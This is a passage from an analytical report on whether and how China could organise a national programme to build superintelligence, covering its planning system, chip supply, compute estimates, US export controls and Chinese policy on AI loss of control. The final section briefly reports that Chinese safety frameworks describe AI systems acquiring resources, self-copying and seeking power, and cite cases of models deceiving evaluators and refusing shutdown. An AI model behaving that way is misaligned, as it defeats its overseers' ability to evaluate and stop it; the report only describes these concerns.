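The classic account of why this happens is *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects by the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. They found that authority below the top was divided among ministries and provinces. A ministry can't give orders to another of the same rank, or to a province, so a project needs the agreement of everyone who could block it. Each asks for something in exchange, and the resulting policy may look quite different from the one the leaders wanted.

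Political scientists call this "fragmented authoritarianism". *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping*, a review of four books by senior scholars, describes it as the dominant Western framework since the Deng era. Guangdong's control over applicants and CRRC's refusal to pay fit it well, and both happened under Xi.

Scholars disagree about how far Xi has ended the bargaining. *Beyond Fragmentation*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that the old account no longer describes Chinese foreign policy and proposes "flexible authoritarianism" instead. *The Power* (2023), in The Diplomat, argues that even Xi can't fully carry out his preferences. Both may be right, because foreign policy needs the cooperation of relatively few people, while a technology programme needs land from cities, loans from banks and engineers from companies, all of which have other uses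 for those resources.

Military-civil fusion is a harder test of Xi's power. The policy is meant to make the armed forces and civilian high-tech industry share technology, and Xi chaired the commission for it. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) calls it one of the party-state's most ambitious recent industrial policies. In 2023 Xi proposed an even larger scheme to integrate the same systems, which Cheung calls "national strategic integration". This suggests the original policy had not removed enough of the barriers between them, although a more hostile world also gave Xi a reason to want closer integration.

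Xi's centralisation of power has probably changed how China chooses its goals more than how it carries them out. Officials who wouldn't dare oppose a priority could still wait for someone else to fund it.

### The new whole-nation system

The new whole-nation system is the Party's remedy for divided effort. The Central Committee called for it in October 2019, COVID-19 delayed it, and in September 2022 a commission chaired by Xi approved guidelines for it, one of five items approved that afternoon. According to Xinhua's readout, the system combines government, market and society. The leadership should pick a few fields that affect China's industry, economy and national security, then identify the core technologies on which a breakthrough depends. The system should have a 权威的决策指挥体系, an "authoritative decision-making and command system", under the Party's central leadership, but companies should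 be the main innovators.

Under Mao, the state usually gave a project to a single research organisation and paid for it. In the new version, according to Cheung, teams from several industries compete for the work, and private money should cover part of the cost. The organisers of the Chang'e-4 mission to the far side of the Moon, for example, accepted bids from outside the aerospace industry.

The Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* reports that the Party credits the system with Chang'e-4, the Beidou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. That credit is partly retrospective, since Chang'e-4 landed nine months before the 2019 meeting and the other two projects were already far along. All three are better evidence that China can run long engineering projects than that the new system improved on the old one.

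The system's main new institution is the innovation consortium, a group of companies, universities and institutes with a shared task. The central government has set up about two dozen, in fields such as machine tools, industrial software and computing networks, each led by a state-owned enterprise. Such a consortium could build data centres and the power lines to supply them. But a state-owned enterprise may be less able to direct DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose staff know far more about frontier models than its managers do.

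### The bomb, the missile and the satellite

When Chinese leaders talk about concentrating resources, they usually have in mind the precedent of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", a programme begun in the mid-1950s to give China nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and put a satellite in orbit in April 1970. It did not test an intercontinental missile at full range until 1980.

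From 1962 a Central Special Commission, chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, supervised all of it. Cheung stresses that China was so poor that it could fund only a few projects, which made choosing easier. Factories and institutes across the country had to supply whatever those projects needed. The commission still had to work through bureaucratic and economic systems that he calls "deeply fragmented", but the threat of war made its demands hard to refuse.

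The programme was expensive for a poor country. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that the atomic bomb alone cost about 10.7 billion yuan by 1964, roughly two years of the official defence budget in the late 1950s. The leaders kept funding the programme through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

This success drew on Soviet help, as the Soviet Union had supplied a missile to copy and much of the design for a uranium plant before it withdrew its experts in 1960. A brief on the whole-nation system, republished by the trade association WITA, says that China developed these weapons within a few years despite losing its main foreign source of technology. Cheung also finds that the originality was mostly in research and didn't extend to production, because China made few of the weapons it had designed.

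The leaders also failed to protect all their scientists. Zhou shielded many during the Cultural Revolution, but he ordered a list of essential specialists only after a mob beat the missile scientist Yao Tongbin to death in 1968.

### The chip fund and the AI megaproject

China set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", in 2014 to build a whole domestic chip industry, a much broader aim than building a bomb. It is organised as an investment company. The finance ministry, state banks and state firms put in capital, and its managers buy shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion yuan in its second, in 2019, and $47 billion in its third, in 2024.

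The fund helped some manufacturers grow, including SMIC, China's leading maker of processors. It also backed businesses controlled by Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate that borrowed heavily and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Local governments pursuing the same priority made worse mistakes on their own. Wuhan Hongxin promised a 128 billion yuan chip factory, took public money and closed in 2021 before starting production.

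In July 2022 the Party's investigators announced inquiries into the fund's chief, Ding Wenwu, and several people who had managed its money. They opened a case against the industry minister the same week, though not necessarily over the fund. His successor, Jin Zhuanglong, lost the post at the end of 2024, reportedly also over suspected corruption, according to Cheung.

Despite all this spending, China still trailed in chips. A 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering placed integrated circuits among the five industries furthest behind the world's leaders, and an update forecast that they would still lag in 2030. The government nevertheless planned up to 500 billion yuan in further chip subsidies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Arcesati. The Big Fund therefore had plenty of money and time, but its managers had to pursue dozens of goals at once and earn a return. With so many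 deals to approve, they also had many opportunities to take bribes.

The AI megaproject that followed the 2017 national plan had the opposite problem. ChinaTalk puts its spending at about $300 million, roughly what two average projects received from the science ministry's main research programme. The ministry divided the money into small grants, as it normally does, and nobody was responsible for building one large system. The first Chinese model to alarm American companies came from DeepSeek, which was then funded entirely by its parent, an investment firm.

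The megaproject shows that little can come of a grand national goal if the leadership doesn't press for a particular result. It wasn't necessarily badly run, since research grants can pay for useful science. An official who received a new instruction about superintelligence might well start by issuing another round of grants.

### The lithography project

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it commercially. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep these machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there.

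Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret state effort to make advanced chips on machines built entirely in China. The account relies on anonymous sources, and Chinese authorities did not comment. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang as the head of the wider chip strategy, and Huawei coordinates companies and institutes that employ thousands of engineers. The total cost is not public.

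The project depends on people who already know how ASML's machines work. Recruiters offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Retired ASML engineers got identity cards in false names and had to use those names even with former colleagues they recognised. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. Some Huawei employees sleep at work and can't go home during the week.

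After about six years, this effort produced a prototype that nearly fills a factory floor and generates EUV light. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had made no working chips by August 2026. The optics are the main difficulty, because the Chinese institutes can't yet make mirrors as good as those from the German company Zeiss.

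Outside experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, are more pessimistic and doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They were responding to a light source announced by a start-up, Langdao Silex, so they may know little about the secret prototype. But Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that researchers are under pressure to show results and can attract funding by publicising prototypes, and this applies to any state programme. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University recalls the excitement over an earlier Chinese lithography machine, and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

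China has got further with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, took in teams from two developers, Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and has begun production. The company started in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan in registered capital, and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James contrasts the five with ASML's 130 a year. The machines still need testing, but this is a recent example of the state combining staff from separate developers in one organisation and getting a product within three years.

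### What a superintelligence programme would have

The nuclear programme succeeded, the AI megaproject produced little of note, and the two chip efforts fall in between. Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference: a known target, one organiser who answers for the result, protection for the scientists, and leaders willing to bear the cost. These conditions are only a rough guide, because they come from a handful of famous cases chosen after the results were known.

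Unlike China's atomic bomb and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography programmes, a superintelligence programme would have no existing example to show that its goal is possible. Chinese physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible because the United States had used two. Chinese lithography engineers can dismantle parts of a working machine. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that because commercial EUV exists, the Chinese "aren't starting from zero". For superintelligence, Chinese scientists disagree about whether language models could lead to it.

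Chang'e-4 is a partial counterexample, because no country had landed on the far side of the Moon before. But its engineers knew what they had to achieve and could calculate most of what it required. The people running a superintelligence programme might not even know whether they were getting closer. A test explosion shows that a bomb works, but an AI laboratory's test scores can rise for years without showing that its approach will lead to superintelligence, and officials under the pressure Kim describes would probably report them anyway.

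The party-state could set nearer targets, such as a cluster of a given size or a model that matches the best American one. It is much better suited to pursuing these. It might then catch up very efficiently but still have no advantage in whatever came next.

A single organiser would be easier to arrange, because Ding already runs the commission and Huawei's role in lithography offers a model for the company in charge. The state could also combine rival AI laboratories, as it combined lithography teams. This would stop them from duplicating work and let them share chips, but end the competition that has let several Chinese laboratories try different approaches. That would be a greater loss in AI, where nobody knows the right approach, than in lithography, where everyone is copying the same machine.

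Beijing can readily give scientists money, housing and secrecy. Huawei keeps its chip teams so isolated that none knows what the others are working on. Such isolation may suit engineers who each reproduce one component, but AI researchers learn a great deal from each other's papers and models, including foreign ones. They would also need protection when they reported bad news. A scientist who told Ding that the chosen method had stalled, or that a system had become dangerous, would be contradicting a priority that Xi had set.

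Making superintelligence a strategic priority would most directly increase the leadership's willingness to pay for it. The leadership kept funding chips after the scandals of 2022 because it thought national security depended on them, and it would presumably treat superintelligence the same way. But heavily indebted cities might struggle to pay their usual share, in which case the central government would have to pay more or accept a smaller programme.

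### How fast, and when

Formal planning is slow. The Central Committee discussed the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the legislature adopted it on 12 March 2026, to run until 2030. According to Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation*, the plan already uses the new whole-nation system to pursue technological independence. The next plan isn't due until 2031, although the government usually reviews progress halfway through each plan, which would be 2028 for the current one.

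The leadership can launch a programme without waiting for the next Five-Year Plan, as it did with the 2017 AI plan and AI Plus. The annual budget in March is a more practical constraint, but the central government can move money before the next budget if Xi wants it to.

The 2027 Party Congress would be the natural place to announce a new priority, because its main report tells officials what to work on for the next five years. Ministers usually change the following March, so a decision made shortly before the congress might go to officials who were about to leave. If the decision came just after the congress, a new team would have five years to carry it out. Xi might also prefer to avoid a disruptive change while he is settling appointments. Provincial leaders hoping for promotion would have a strong incentive to respond quickly and visibly, which could lead them to put ceremonies ahead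 of research.

An emergency could override all of this. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the leadership decided that national security was in grave danger and started a crash weapons effort, the 995 programme. Cheung says the highest leaders supervised it directly and that it included anti-satellite weapons, stealth fighters and anti-ship missiles. The leadership decided quickly, but the weapons took years to develop. China first destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in January 2007, nearly eight years after the bombing, and its first stealth fighter flew in January 2011.

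The response to COVID-19 showed the same difference between giving orders and solving problems. Local officials suppressed early warnings for weeks. Once Xi publicly ordered action on 20 January 2020, the authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, within three days, and builders finished two emergency hospitals there in about two weeks. This was possible because China already had the police, builders and concrete it needed.

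In a superintelligence emergency, the leadership could probably stop companies from releasing models, restrict researchers' travel and reassign existing chips within days or weeks. Setting up a new organisation with a budget and staff might take several months. More advanced chips would take years unless China could buy them, and no precedent gives a useful estimate of how long the research itself would take.

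## A national effort to build superintelligence

A crash programme to build superintelligence would need researchers, data centres, electricity, money and chips. China could probably find most of these at home within a year or two, but not the chips. Chinese factories make too few good ones, and the United States restricts sales of better ones to China. In November 2026 it also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Whoever ran the programme would have to decide, above all, who got the chips.

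### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", which measure a chip's rated speed against that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. One ChinaTalk analyst estimated China's total at about 2.7 million by adding up known shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign capacity. A colleague who hadn't seen that number estimated how much compute Chinese companies' work requires and got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* says the second method involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

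Much of China's compute is smuggled or rented. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google owned about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Smuggled chips could add 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, though Epoch AI's estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. Production is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory silicon that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to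 run out this year. Chinese memory makers are only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a model called the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. It is good at reading a user's prompt but slow at work that moves a lot of data.

If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch expects it to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. A shift in priority might not raise that number much. Epoch assumes that Huawei will get 65% of the HBM made that year by CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The government could order CXMT to sell all its HBM to Huawei, but then Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers would get none, and the national total would stay about the same. New memory factories would help, but slowly. On very optimistic assumptions about their growth, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030,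 still far below what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Some people in the industry are more hopeful. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind and that the only real problem is making enough of them, which he expects to ease in about five years. 聯合新聞網, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese manufacturers plan to raise monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2030. Even if they succeed, the chips made from those wafers will also need memory.

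### What 100,000 chips could train

Suppose the programme put 100,000 chips in one place, each rated at 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 30% of their rated speed. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform:

100,000 × (8 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese cluster would perform about two-fifths as many.

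The speed in this example is a round number. Huawei rates its new Ascend 950 at 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. At that speed, the 100-day run would total 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about half of Grok 4's total, and the cluster would need 193 days to match Grok 4. But training a model accurately is harder with eight-bit numbers than with sixteen-bit ones, and chips usually run at about half the speed with sixteen. With sixteen-bit numbers, the 100-day total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

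Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910, was faster on paper than the 950. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports results that imply about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with eight-bit whole numbers. Epoch explains that the 910's processors were larger and that many reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 950 relies mainly on China's SMIC, which makes more defective chips, so Huawei probably shrank the processors to waste less silicon.

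The 30% assumption has some support. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports reaching 30.0% while training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup. Keeping 100,000 chips busy would be harder. At 18.9%, an Ascend 950 cluster would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A run can also fail altogether. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

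DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, the version with HBM, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. On the same assumptions, that cluster could match Grok 4's training run in about four months. Epoch's estimates imply that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, a quarter of them with smuggled memory, so DeepSeek's order equals about half of that year's output. China could therefore probably train a model on the scale of Grok 4 with its own chips in 2027, two years after xAI did.

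### Chips for AI researchers

A country that hoped to reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement would need chips to run AI researchers as well as to train them.

The paper by Zuo and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many copies of a model a cluster could run. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, on Ascend 910 chips. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens (pieces of words) a second while giving each user about 20 a second, which is like running nearly 100 copies of R1 at once. When each copy had to write more than three times as fast, a chip could run only about eight. A cluster of 100,000 chips could therefore run between 800,000 and almost 10 million copies, or fewer if some chips had to be set aside to read the copies' input.

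This seemingly large number of researchers comes from an easy test. R1 was an old model by late 2026, and each copy had only about 4,000 tokens of text to work from. An AI agent on a long research project might need hundreds of thousands of tokens, and every copy's text takes up memory, the component China is shortest of.

The AI researchers would also need to test their ideas by training experimental models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so a lead in compute tends to become a lead in algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter chip controls, but the argument is sound. If a million AI researchers had to share 100,000 chips, they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, and every chip they used would be unavailable for training the next large model.

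### Money and electricity

Money would be less of a constraint than chip supply. Epoch assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, so a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $2 billion, excluding buildings and networking. The Bank of China's AI programme alone comes to about $28 billion a year. A national programme could afford several such clusters if Huawei could make the chips.

China couldn't match American spending, though. AI companies worldwide now invest almost $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and most of the largest spenders are American. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). When supply can't grow quickly, extra money mostly raises prices. Huawei has already raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

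Electricity is China's clearest advantage. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 200 megawatts, which a single power station can supply. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that China had built about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. He expected the largest clusters eventually to need 100 gigawatts, 500 times as much as the 100,000-chip cluster. Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, but China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries.

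### Export controls and the November rule

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip policy during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible for the US Commerce Department to decide case by case on applications to sell certain chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China to half of what its maker sells in the United States.

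Beijing limited purchases of the H200 anyway. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by 聯合新聞網, Ding Xuexiang told large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor. The sources also say he and other senior officials took offence when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China was getting Nvidia's "fourth best" product. Regulators then privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, while publicly raising doubts about the security of its chips.

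The November rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries' data centres and use them over the internet. Earlier American controls covered the sale of chips but mostly didn't stop this. The Commerce Department released the rule on 16 November, as Trump was leaving to meet Xi in Shenzhen, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). It took effect three days later.

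Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At 30% of their rated eight-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about 35 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several connected sites.

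Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes several other provisions. Chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences unless they are going to certain American companies, and the United Arab Emirates faces a similar rule. A data centre can't evade the limit by serving a foreign customer that trains models for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which should help online shops and social media. The department also says an older rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, so some arrangements that companies thought were legal may not have been.

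The rule can also cover chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's owner needs a licence to start using such chips for Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that already serve these customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

It is too early to know how much the rule will slow Chinese laboratories. Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are and reporting it truthfully, and the department could still grant licences. But Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. If the rule works, they will be limited to Huawei chips, smuggled chips and whatever chips Washington allows them to buy.

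The export controls also give China a reason to keep quiet about a crash programme. Beijing could immediately drop its own objections to Nvidia and let companies buy as many H200s as Washington allowed, but Washington could stop the sales almost as quickly if it learned what the chips were for. A leadership that had decided to build superintelligence would do better to buy the chips before announcing the programme, if it announced it at all.

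### Three ways to organise the work

Beijing's simplest option would be to increase funding for the companies already competing, through subsidies, cheap loans and compute vouchers. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu could keep trying different methods, so if one chose the wrong method, the others might not. They could also keep their foreign customers, and their researchers could continue publishing, which helps with recruitment.

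The drawback is that each company would have too few chips. If five companies shared Huawei's 320,000 950DTs equally, each could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a third of what training Grok 4 took. All the chips together could perform 8.3 × 10²⁶. The companies would also bid against one another for a fixed supply, so much of the subsidy would go to Huawei.

Pooling compute under state direction would address this directly. Companies would stay separate, but officials would decide who could use the largest clusters and for how long. The government already works with SMIC, Huawei and other designers to allocate SMIC's advanced manufacturing capacity, according to Paul Triolo in the Asia Society collection, and it could allocate finished chips the same way. Huawei's products suit this plan. Its stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of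 them, and it says it will soon be able to connect up to 100,000 in one cluster.

Pooling existing chips would be much harder than pooling new ones. China's current stock is a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips spread over many sites, and engineers can't easily combine them in one training run. Even within a single Huawei cluster, data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Epoch notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the work. The chips are also often busy serving paying customers, and companies would lose that capacity. Officials would have to judge which laboratory had the best idea, and companies would put more effort into persuading them.

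The most drastic option is a single closed laboratory. The state would move the best researchers from rival companies to one site, put one person in charge and give the site every good chip. The researchers could share methods that their employers now keep secret. The laboratory could also guard its models much more closely than a company with thousands of staff and an international business.

But a closed laboratory would have to choose between rival routes to AGI. It would lose the income that companies earn abroad, and it would be an obvious target for American sanctions. Epoch thinks Huawei's programming tools, which are years behind Nvidia's, might improve faster if many Chinese laboratories use them and share what they learn, but a secret laboratory would share less. Some of the best researchers might not want to live at a guarded site and stop publishing, even for a lot of money.

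Pooling looks like the best compromise for a country in China's position, because it addresses the chip shortage without ending competition between ideas. It would also be easier to reverse, since the state could later turn a pooled cluster into a closed laboratory but would have trouble rebuilding five competing companies it had merged. Triolo expects state-backed clouds, telecom operators and state laboratories to be the first users of Huawei's new 8,192-chip systems, so part of a pooled national cluster may form even if no one decides to build one.

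### Signs of closer control

China has started to treat its AI researchers and companies as national assets, although the evidence is patchy. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to the company's parent. Officials could impose limits like these because they worry about leaks, poaching or arrests abroad, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

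Foreign takeovers have also become harder. Meta announced at the end of 2025 that it would buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. By July, according to Asia Society, Tencent was reportedly buying Manus instead, for more than Meta had offered. If so, Chinese founders will have noticed that moving a company to Singapore doesn't necessarily put it beyond Beijing's reach.

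There is less evidence of a retreat from open-weight models. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Alibaba does this with some of its models, but laboratory leaders in Shanghai described that as a business decision. Kristy Loke expects Beijing to forbid clear misuse and perhaps require testing before release, but she sees little incentive for a blanket ban.

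These controls would help a crash programme, because the state would already know who the important researchers are and have some practice at keeping them in the country. But they are not evidence that such a programme has begun, especially while companies can still give away their best models.

### What China could get from abroad

The US government and American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of closing part of the gap by taking what they can't build or buy. Chinese officials have called such accusations groundless and say China protects intellectual property. The accusations cover several practices, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

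Chip smuggling is the best documented method. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. A court may reject some of these allegations.

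More smuggling would help a crash programme but couldn't bring it level with the United States. Epoch estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fake accounts to distil American models, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this claim, and distillation is hard to measure from outside because a laboratory can also use a rival's model for ordinary purposes. Distillation could not put a programme in the lead, and it doesn't work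 on models that American companies keep private.

Recruitment might be more useful, since a researcher who has worked on the latest American models can explain why a method works and which others failed. The state has already paid large bonuses to recruit foreign-trained chip engineers for its lithography project. AI researchers might be harder to attract if they expected the state to take their passports when they arrived.

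Stealing a model's weights would give China the whole model at once. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal weights. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could put copies to work without training its own. But it would still need chips to run them, and American laboratories would keep improving their own models. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of smuggling, renting and distilling, but not of stealing weights. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because spies would try to hide it.

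### AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness*

Two American works describe a Chinese crash programme in some detail. In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, China's leader had hoped to rely on manufacturing, but he becomes convinced that China must not fall behind in AI and commits to a national effort in mid-2026. The state starts to nationalise AI research and brings the best researchers into a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent. It builds an enormous data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, with secure housing for the researchers. The group soon controls almost half of China's AI compute and receives more than 80% of the new chips. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the leading American model.

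The scenario's starting conditions were close to the truth. In the scenario, China had about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best models were about six months behind. Epoch's figures suggest that China had around 10% at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and most estimates put the lag at six to eight months.

The scenario's account of what China would do has been much less accurate. By late 2026, no outside observer had seen the companies merge or their researchers move to a guarded zone. DeepSeek most resembles DeepCent, as it is partly state-owned and plans a cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. But that is equal to about 80,000 H100s, or about 3% of China's compute, compared with almost half in the scenario. China's leaders could still make this decision later, and a secret programme might not be visible yet. However, a programme that used half the country's chips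 would be hard to hide because everyone else would notice the shortage.

Aschenbrenner expected the Party to make an extraordinary effort once it "wakes up to AGI", and thought China could then compete by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He accepted that Chinese factories would struggle to make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, but thought 7-nanometre chips were good enough. He estimated that Huawei's chips gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's, but a rich state could pay more. The largest clusters would then be limited by electricity and construction, and China is good at supplying power and building.

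He was roughly right about cost. Epoch finds that Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the Ascend 950DT. He also saw that Chinese laboratories could get much closer to the best American ones than they were in 2024, although they seem to have done it mainly through their own research, distillation and rented chips. But he wrongly expected that chips would not be the main constraint. He admitted that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, then assumed that it could probably make enough within a few years. His discussion of Chinese chips doesn't mention high-bandwidth memory, which is now the main obstacle.

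The Party hasn't made the effort Aschenbrenner described, so events can't show whether it would succeed. The figures for 2026 suggest that an effort started now would be badly short of chips until at least 2028, even if the government managed everything else well. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger if superintelligence arrives later, because by the early 2030s China might have enough memory-chip factories for its surplus electricity to be an advantage, and perhaps its own EUV machines.

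## Restraint at home: Party control, social stability and fear of losing control

If China's leaders expected superintelligence, they would have reasons to hold it back as well as to build it. They might fear a system that nobody could control, an AI or a company powerful enough to rival the Party, or unemployment bad enough to cause unrest. Only the fear of an uncontrollable system is a strong reason to slow research. Leaders could address the other two fears while continuing to build, by restricting who owned and used the technology to prevent rivals and limiting its use at work to protect jobs.

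Chinese rules and speeches already touch on each of these fears. But officials wrote them with chatbots and agents in mind, so they are only indirect evidence of what the leadership would do about superintelligence.

### A system that nobody can control

Loss of control (失控) has been part of Chinese AI policy since September 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration oversaw the first AI Safety Governance Framework. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the framework did not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability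 and humanity's long-term survival.

TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, kept the principle in the September version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, notes that this version also discusses real cases in which models deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down.

In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt superintelligence research, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it chose encouraging lines. Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, thinks this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically. He had raised loss of control in January,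 but at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general.

It isn't clear what Xi meant. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But he also distinguished risks "inherent" in AI from "secondary" ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. The Foreign Ministry has since repeated the warning. On 15 September, a day after complaining about threat narratives, Guo Jiakun said that countries must strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

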